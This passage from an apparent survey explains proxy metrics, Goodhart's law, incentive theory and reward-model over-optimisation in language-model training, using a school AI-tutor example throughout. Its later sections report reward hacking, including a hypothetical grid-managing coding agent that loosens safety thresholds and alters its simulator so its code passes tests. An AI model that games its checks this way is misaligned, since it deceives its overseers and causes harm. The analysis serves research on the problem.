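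With the full data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Six quarters of signals passed the test for surrogacy but failed the one for comparability: people with the same signals and background had somewhat different outcomes in Riverside and in the other counties. The difference was only 1.1 percentage points, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range was from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Even the direction of the effect therefore depended on assumptions that nobody could have tested at the time, because the two datasets did not record both treatment and outcome for any one person.

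*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success with a surrogate index. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue from customers over 18 months. However, choosing which customers to target by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

Two successes do not establish that the method works for AI tutors. Athey and colleagues accept that surrogacy will often be doubtful in a single application, and propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A district could have some confidence in an index that had been accurate for ten earlier tutors, but less if the new tutor worked very differently from them.

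### An index for the AI tutor, and how it fails

Suppose the vendor has records of pupils who used its practice software before it added the AI tutor, and who took an unaided test of unfamiliar problems a year later. A regression on these records gives

predicted score = 20 + 0.5 × weekly test score + 0.2 × persistence,

where both scores are out of 100 and persistence is the percentage of errors after which a pupil tries again without a hint. The district randomly assigns half its classes to use the tutor for a month. Pupils in these classes score 6 points higher on the weekly test, and their persistence is 5 points higher. The estimated effect a year later is

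0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 points,

and the district buys the tutor.

But suppose the tutor also sets up every problem for the pupils, so they get less practice at deciding which method to use. The weekly test does not pick this up, because its questions all use the method taught that week. Nor does persistence. If the lost practice costs pupils 7 points a year later, the true effect is

4 − 7 = −3 points.

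The district has bought a tutor that leaves its pupils worse off, although both signals improved and the arithmetic was right. Surrogacy failed because, among pupils with the same test score and the same persistence, those who had used the tutor did 7 points worse. Any loss of more than 4 points that the signals miss would outweigh the estimated gain of 4. Enrolling more classes in the trial would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

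Such a loss is a realistic worry, given the experiment in which pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice but worse in a later exam. The district could test for it with a short exercise in which pupils choose a method without solving the problem, and add the result to the index. But someone would have to suspect the loss before thinking of the exercise. Forty signals from the tutor's logs might all miss it, because the logs mostly record what pupils do while the tutor is helping them.

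Comparability could also fail. If the tutor narrows down the options after each mistake, pupils may keep trying because it has become easy, and persistence may no longer predict the later outcome. Its weight for these pupils should then be 0 instead of 0.2, which would cut the original estimate from 4 points to 3.

### Learning from past experiments

The weights in a surrogate index usually come from comparing different people, so they may partly reflect a hidden common cause, such as how much free time each person has for an app. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that analysts who don't correct for this overestimate long-term effects, and that a change could even raise short-term engagement while reducing the number of users who stay.

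Large online platforms can also use evidence from past A/B tests, in which they showed a changed version of the product to a random group of users. Many platforms run more than 10,000 of these tests a year. Each past test shows how a change affected a quick metric and, if the test ran long enough, the long-term metric. Analysts can then choose the quick metric whose movements best matched those of the long-term metric across past changes, rather than across individual people.

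Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a way to do this at Google. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

quality = corr(Δ*N*, Δ*P*) / √(1 + noise / Var(Δ*P*)),

where Δ*N* and Δ*P* are the true effects of a change on the long-term outcome and on the proxy, Var(Δ*P*) is how much the proxy's true effects vary from one change to another, and noise is the variance of the measurement error. The numerator rewards agreement with the long-term goal, and the denominator penalises a proxy that is too noisy to read.

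The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose return visits have a correlation of 0.9 with the long-term goal and a noise ratio of 8, while clicks have a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5. Return visits have a quality of 0.9/√9 = 0.30 and clicks 0.5/√1.5 = 0.41, so clicks are better. With sixteen times as many users, the noise ratios fall to a sixteenth. The quality becomes 0.73 for return visits and 0.49 for clicks, so return visits are much better.

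Experiments only estimate the true effects, and the errors in two metrics are often correlated. If the treatment group happens to contain unusually keen users, clicks and long-term visits will both look higher even if the change did nothing. In one simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, but the errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. Correlating the measured effects would give about 0.53. They avoid this by estimating the errors from the data within each experiment and removing their contribution to the correlation.

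They tried the method on 307 past tests of a recommendation system, combining three metrics chosen by experts. On tests they had not used to set the weights, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. The gain is real but small, and 0.30 is not a high correlation. Under their statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.30 implies that the proxy's measured effect would have the same sign as the true long-term effect only about 60% of the time. A platform can do better by acting only on clear results, but the 60% figure is still useful for judging how much to trust the best available proxy.

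Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, treat sensitivity and agreement with the long-term goal separately. Sensitivity here means statistical power, or how likely an experiment is to detect an effect on the metric. They estimate it as the share of past experiments in which the metric moved by a statistically significant amount, and they measure agreement by correlation. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, more sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the long-term goal. The early value of the long-term metric itself, the number of daily users, agreed best with the goal and was the least sensitive.

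Their method searches for weighted combinations of metrics that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination is better on one count without being worse on the other. People at the company still have to choose one from the range of candidates it produces. Zito and colleagues checked their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments and found it 8.5 times as sensitive as the early number of daily users. When the long-term metric moved significantly, the proxy also did 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for early daily users, and it never moved significantly in the opposite direction. In other analyses, such reversals occurred in fewer than 1% of experiments.

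This is impressive for a company that wants faster decisions, but they built the proxy using the last week of a 30-day experiment as the "long-term" outcome. That gives a school district little reassurance, and a district also doesn't have several hundred similar trials from which to learn the weights.

### How often early signals point the wrong way

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that early and late effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts thought the early value of the long-term metric was often hard to improve on, and many distrusted elaborate indices, partly because colleagues stop trusting an index when nobody can explain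 why it changed.

That seems to conflict with the job-training test in Riverside, where the simple early average was badly wrong about the size of the effect. But the average had the right sign, and the experts mostly had in mind whether two measures lead to the same decision. A simple measure may be enough to decide whether to launch a free feature. A district weighing a tutor's benefit against its price also needs to know how large the benefit is, so it has more to gain from an index.

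The experts named content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games among the areas where short-term and long-term effects most often go in opposite directions. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube did roughly the reverse and demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. An AI tutor seems closer to these cases than to a new button, since giving pupils the answer is an easy way to please them now but leaves them learning less.

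The evidence that reversals are rare is also weaker than it looks. Companies usually stop an experiment when its early results are obviously bad, so they seldom learn what would have happened later. A comparison that stops at two months would miss a reversal as slow as the one at Facebook. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run some long experiments to validate an index, though even a few are very valuable. They also warn against applying an index from one kind of change to another. For example, if engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the old relationship would probably no longer hold.

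### Engagement and what users say they want

All these methods take the long-term outcome as given. A platform that chose daily users as its outcome could build an index that predicts daily users well and still not know whether people were glad to have used the product.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what people engage with and what they say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

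Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm led people to spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological feed's, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Across all topics, the tweets it selected were more hostile towards the other political side, and the political ones made readers feel worse about that side. Both feeds drew partly on accounts that people had chosen to follow, so the choice of accounts cannot easily explain the difference.

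The researchers then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets for each person by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. The feed was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If the objective includes a public that can tolerate disagreement, users' stated preferences are therefore another proxy with its own bias.

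The re-ranking was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. With more to choose from, people might have welcomed civil tweets from their political opponents. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The study measured their immediate reactions, so it cannot show whether either kind of feed changes anyone's views over time. It is fairly good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political content, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform switched from ranking by one to ranking by the other.

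Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. The tie-break greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. It also added an aim that the researchers chose, since ranking by users' ratings alone had done little to reduce attacks on their opponents.

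## When maximising a proxy lowers the true objective

Suppose the school district finds an index that has predicted algebra performance well, and promises the vendor a bonus for every point pupils gain on it. The vendor will then put its effort into whatever raises the index most easily. Pupils may gain less than the index suggests, or end up worse off than they would have been without the bonus. Economists have studied this problem in how people are paid, and AI researchers have more recently studied what happens when a system maximises a proxy without limit.

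### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

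In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and thinking skills, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* for each point on the test. The bonus that is best for the school and the teacher together is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *R*).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal values of effort on basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. The teacher gives up *k* units of effort on thinking skills for each extra unit on basic skills. *R* is a risk penalty that grows with the error in the test and the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay.

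If *B*₁ is 3, *B*₂ is 4, *k* is 0.5 and there is no risk, the best bonus is 3 − 2 = 1. A school that ignored thinking skills would set it at 3. If *B*₂ were 8, the formula would give −1, and any bonus would do more harm than good. But *k* can also be negative, because teaching basic skills may make thinking skills easier to teach. The best bonus is then larger than it would be if the two tasks were unrelated. So rewarding a measurable task does not always backfire, and the dispute about teachers' pay depends partly on the actual value of *k*.

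Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why many contracts contain no bonus. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without careful work, and an hour on either task takes the builder the same effort. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes rushing pay better than being careful, so the builder stops being careful altogether. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even for a builder who does not mind risk. Real builders probably respond less drastically, because few would find the two kinds of work perfectly interchangeable.

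Their evidence from the fast-food industry fits the theory. Franchisees paid the parent company at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might sacrifice that value for current sales. Other explanations are possible, since franchisees and managers may be different kinds of people.

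An employer can also reduce the conflict by putting the easily measured tasks in one job with a strong bonus and the remaining tasks in another with a fixed wage. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, proposes hiring managers who already care more than the firm does about whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then offer strong bonuses for what it measures well. This could explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments choose a chief executive who shares those commitments but tie little of the executive's pay to meeting them.

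All of these solutions rely on people doing some useful work without a bonus. Training a model to raise a score has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage.

### Distortion as an angle

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk and distortion. Risk is the part of the score that the worker does not control. Distortion, which has a simple geometric form, is the mismatch between the actions that raise the score and the actions that create value.

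Suppose the vendor can put effort *a*₁ into drilling this week's method and effort *a*₂ into teaching pupils to choose between methods. The value to pupils is 3*a*₁ + 4*a*₂, but the weekly test score is just *a*₁. On a graph, the direction that creates most value is an arrow to (3, 4), and the direction that the test rewards is an arrow to (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is

cos *θ* = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.6,

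where 5 and 1 are the lengths of the arrows. The angle is about 53 degrees.

If effort costs the vendor ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) and there is no risk, the best possible bonus achieves cos²*θ* of the greatest possible surplus (value minus cost), which is 36% here. Adding some questions about choosing a method might change the score to 2*a*₁ + *a*₂. This would reduce the angle to 27 degrees and raise the share to 80%, although the test would still give too much weight to drilling. Marking the test out of 200 instead of 100 would make no difference, because the district could halve the bonus per point. At 90 degrees no bonus increases the surplus, and beyond 90 degrees effort that raises the score reduces the value.

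The score and the value can be highly correlated even when the angle is large, because able pupils may do well both on the weekly test and a year later, whatever the vendor does.

### What happens to the features a proxy omits

In Baker's model, the vendor's two kinds of effort do not compete, so a moderate bonus for the weekly test wastes an opportunity but does not reduce other teaching. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which everything competes for limited resources and an AI system keeps maximising its proxy for as long as it can.

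In this model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility rises with every feature, while the proxy omits at least one and rises with the rest. Every feature uses up resources, so a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a limit. Each feature also has a lower bound.

They prove that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. Suppose that some omitted feature *k* is still above its floor in the final state *s*. The system can reduce that feature by a small amount *ε* and use the resources this frees to raise a feature *j* that the proxy includes by a small amount *δ*. In the resulting state

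*s*′ = *s* − *εe*ₖ + *δe*ⱼ,

where *e*ₖ and *e*ⱼ stand for one unit of each feature, the proxy score is higher. The loss of *k* does not affect the score and the gain in *j* raises it. So *s* was not the maximum after all.

The system lowers the omitted features because they use resources that could raise the score, not because it is hostile to them. The proof would fail if raising an omitted feature reduced the resources needed to raise an included one, as when *k* is negative in the teaching formula. For example, if having pupils explain a method takes fewer resources than any other way of getting them to pass the weekly test, a vendor that maximises test scores will have them do it.

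Their main example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the company can measure only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero. Maximising the sum of those two gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the feed started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, its total was 18, so maximising the proxy made it worse. In their simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, total utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two features the company maximises.

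Omitted features may be acceptable at their floors if the floors are high enough, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and feasible with the available resources, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

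### Neth's example and his alternative conditions

Neth uses a small example to show what this result leaves open. True utility is *x* + *y*, where *x* might be happiness and *y* beauty. The proxy is *x* alone, both floors are zero, and the resource constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has *x* = *y* = 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy reduces *y* to zero and raises *x* to 4.25, so true utility ends at 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

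The proxy does well at first because the system, starting from (3, 3), can use spare resources to raise *x* to 3.58 before it has to reduce *y*.

| *y* | Highest possible *x* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Each unit of *y* given up adds less *x* than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. A system that maximises only *x* still makes that trade. Over-optimisation therefore also happens from (2, 2). The final utility of 4.25 is higher than the starting utility, but utility could have reached at least 6 along the way.

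The example satisfies compactness, so Neth objects that the condition is too weak to explain why maximising a proxy does harm. Compactness guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough. With a floor of −10 for *y*, the system would gain another 0.07 of *x* and true utility would fall to −5.68. With a floor of zero, someone who started at (2, 2) is no worse off than if the system had done nothing.

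He also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose true utility is

1 / (1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks every state exactly as *x* + *y* does, so maximising *x* is the same mistake as before. But every affordable state now has a utility above 0, including states with *y* at minus a million. The set of affordable states with a utility of at least 0 therefore has no boundary in that direction, and compactness fails. A condition meant to identify harmful proxies should not depend on whether the worst outcomes are infinitely bad.

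Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current state. A system that settles at the proxy's maximum then ends up in a worse state than the current one. In the example, Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), where the current state is worth 6 and the best state without any *y* is worth 4.25.

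Actual Balance comes close to assuming what Neth wants to prove, since the theorem already establishes that the omitted feature will end at its floor. But people can often judge whether it holds. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for their having no significance, the department will eventually do worse than it does now. The school district could ask whether any improvement in weekly test scores would make up for pupils never being able to choose a method for themselves. It would presumably say no, so it has good reason not to let the vendor maximise those scores indefinitely. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of outcomes, while compactness depends on numerical values.

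He uses the same framework to ask when the true objective is worth measuring. The ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy, or 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 in the example. Finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile if the effort reduces utility by less than 2.39. The loss compared with today is 1.75 if the current state is (3, 3) and −0.25, a slight gain, if it is (2, 2), so a regulator who only checks whether things have got worse could miss most of the ideal proxy loss.

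These results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the harm arrives. A vendor with a small team may never get near the proxy's maximum. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that more capable AI systems will get much closer to it. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, causing more damage than an incompetent agent could.

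They prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy that is safe for a very capable agent to maximise must contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. For the coding agent, they suggest millions or billions of terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. This is very unrealistic, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are. They extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that nothing learned about one group applies to another. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a fixed proxy when the system maximising it can bring about almost anything, but the estimate in terabytes deserves little weight.

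### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Competition for resources is one of several ways a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The regressional variant comes from error in the measurement. Suppose a proxy equals the true objective plus independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. For an option that scores *M* points above average, the expected true value above average is

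*M* × Var(objective) / (Var(objective) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a tutor that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. The district will be disappointed, but the top-scoring tutor is still its best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to handle, because a designer who knows the size of the errors can discount high scores accordingly.

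However, the effect depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the objective's, very large errors are more common than very large true values, and the proxy and the objective are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. A district choosing from thousands of tutors might then do better to avoid those with the very highest scores.

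In the extremal variant, optimisation moves the system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the true objective. The designer may have fitted too simple a formula. For example, retrying after an error may correlate with learning among pupils who retry 30% to 60% of the time, but a pupil who always retries may just be guessing. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can handle and the readings come out too low. Both problems are hard to predict from past data.

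The causal variant arises when someone intervenes on a system and changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The vendor could make a similar mistake in good faith by enlarging the "try again" button because persistent pupils learn more. Persistence would rise, but pupils might understand no more than before.

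The adversarial variant requires another party with different goals. Sometimes a reward creates the problem, as when people in Hanoi bred rats for the bounty. In other cases, the party already has its own aim and exploits a measure it knows people will use. A vendor that wants schools to renew their subscriptions could look for features that raise both renewals and the index. A district that chose tutors by the index would then select partly for whatever keeps schools subscribed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured over-optimisation in language models, but it presents its results as unlikely to cover this variant, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

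Several variants often occur together. For example, a bonus can lead a vendor to push an index into a range where it no longer tracks the true objective, which is both adversarial and extremal. The theorem about omitted features also helps explain why correlations disappear. Happiness and beauty may have risen together while nobody was maximising either, but a system that maximises happiness alone will eventually give up beauty to get more happiness.

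### Which remedy addresses which failure

Stopping early works best against the extremal variant and the loss of omitted features, since the damage from both tends to come late. In Neth's example, a system that started at (3, 3) and stopped at *x* = 3.58 would get almost all the possible benefit. Stopping early is the wrong response to ordinary regressional error, because a higher score still predicts a better outcome on average. It also doesn't help much when the proxy does harm from the beginning, which Actual Balance allows.

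Someone also has to notice that the true objective has started to fall. Neth accepts that this is often hard when effects are delayed or have other possible causes. A district that waits a year for results will already have used the tutor all that time, and worse results might come from a shortage of maths teachers. With an AI system, early stopping also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

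Limiting optimisation addresses the same failures without requiring anyone to spot the turning point. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its behaviour before training on the proxy. Marklund and colleagues represent this as choosing the behaviour *P* that maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy score) − *D*(*P*, *P*₀),

where *P*₀ is the original behaviour, *D* measures the distance from it, and a larger *λ* means more pressure to raise the score. They prove that however little information a designer can supply, there is some proxy and some value of *λ* for which the system does better than the original behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is encouraging, but the proof only establishes that a suitable combination exists. A designer with a particular proxy still has to find a safe *λ*, and a cautious choice gives up some of the benefit. A small bonus in a teacher's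 contract works on a similar principle.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more precise limit that forbids the system from changing any feature the proxy omits. This directly prevents it from diverting resources away from those features. From (2, 2) in Neth's example, holding *y* at 2 would let *x* rise to 4, for a total of 6 instead of 4.25. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the designer would have to prevent changes in features that perhaps nobody has listed, let alone measured.

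Adding features to the proxy reduces distortion because fewer features are neglected. In the social media example with floors of zero, proxies that add up one, two, three and all four features lead to total utilities of 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20. A feed that started with a total utility of 18 would therefore still get worse under a three-feature proxy. Combining several measurements of the same thing also helps with the regressional variant, provided that their errors are independent, but helps less with the causal variant. Manheim suggests judging basketball players by height, athleticism, skill and experience instead of height alone, but calls this only a partial solution unless it is clear what causes good play. For a tutor, the best way to find out what causes learning is probably an experiment that changes one thing, such as the size of the button, and measures what pupils can do later.

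Designers can address the loss of omitted features by revising the proxy during use, so that it omits different ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the gain in true utility from raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. The designer includes the most sensitive features, lets the system improve them for a while, and then checks which features are now most sensitive. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a unit of resources spent on *y* adds four times as much utility as a unit spent on *x*, so the designer should now make *y* the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision can keep improving true utility if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If each proxy also pairs the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one, and the system can hold all other features constant,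 the process leads to the best possible state.

Neth points out that this requires the designer to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every stage. A designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. But a district could do a rougher version by interviewing a sample of pupils each term, finding out which part of algebra they understood least, and giving that part more weight in the next term's test.

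Revising a proxy can also help against gaming, but usually only after someone has discovered the gaming. Manheim recommends trying to imagine in advance how people could exploit a measure, and lists secrecy, randomisation and choosing the measure afterwards as other defences. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anticipating failures can be enough for a capable AI system. A designer can usually correct a failure after identifying it, but there may be far too many possible failures to list beforehand.

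## Reward models, rubrics and user ratings in training language models

Researchers can study over-optimisation more closely in language models than in schools or firms because they can train a model against a proxy for as long as they like and grade its answers at every stage. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives the model a prompt, collects several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a program, a reward model, or a rubric that another model applies.

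### Three ways to score an answer

When a program checks a model's answer, developers call the reward based on that check a verifiable reward. For a maths problem, the model puts its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the program compares it with the known answer. For code, the program runs the model's code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero almost entirely in this way, and that the model's accuracy on an American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, neither of which affected the score. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, even though this made performance slightly worse.

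Programs are well suited to grading tasks where a rule can recognise success, and anyone who reads code can inspect the program and run it again. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation. But these checks are narrow in what they measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

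Most requests have no answer key. A person can judge how helpful a reply is, but only by reading it carefully, and nobody could do that for every answer a model writes in training. OpenAI gives this as its reason for using a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number *r* so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

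If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

A reward model suits open-ended requests where people can recognize a good answer but can't write down what makes it good, though it is the hardest of the three proxies to inspect. A person can read the comparisons it was trained on and test it with their own answers, but its score is computed from millions or billions of parameters and comes with no explanation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes newer reward models that write out a verdict with reasons. These reasons make obvious mistakes easier to spot, but they may not be what determined the verdict.

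DeepSeek used reward models for general questions but not for maths and code, because it had found reward models prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained games its reward. In the last stage of training R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

A rubric breaks quality into written criteria, usually with weights. Another language model, the judge, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 7 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking an answer with a program is a special case of this method, with only one criterion.

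Rubrics suit tasks such as medical advice, where someone can list much of what a good answer needs. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. One criterion requires the right age range, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Anyone can read the list and object that requiring that exact phrase is silly. But the judge that applies the rubric is as opaque as a reward model, so a person can't inspect how it decides whether an answer meets the criteria.

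Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to improve rubrics by fitting their text to known outcomes. AI agents did simulated customer-service tasks, and a program checked whether each task had succeeded. A model then revised the rubric until the verdicts of a judge using it agreed better with the program's. On new tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% under a generic rubric. The difference was only three attempts, and the judge's overall agreement with the program was not significantly better.

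Their argument about errors is more useful than their result. Passing a bad attempt is worse than failing a good one, because it may put a broken agent into service, while failing a good one only requires a retry. The difference is probably greater in training, because training makes any behavior that wrongly passes more common.

### The 2022 experiment on reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how hard a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model.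 They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n*,

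KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. If *d* is the square root of the KL, the improvement in the gold score was close to

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* reflects the early gains and *β* reflects how quickly the small reward model's errors reduce them. Their values differ between the two methods. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the peak would be at *d* = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25. This corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would make the selected answer worse on average, although its score from the small reward model would keep rising.

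Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they tolerated more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. In this set-up, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked only as early stopping, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from it.

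These results are dated, since the language models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Newer models would not remove a second limitation, which is that the "true" reward came from another model, called the gold model. The experiment therefore measured how far one model departs from another that it learned to imitate. If the gold model overrated long answers, the experiment would have counted longer answers as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the gap between the labels and what people want.

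Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL that the developer allows. Once *K* reaches about log *M*, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand doubles log *M*, so it supports twice as much optimisation but raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. Their proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, which is unrealistic, but the formula fitted their experiments very well. The experiments still used a model as the source of truth.

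### How models exploit rubrics

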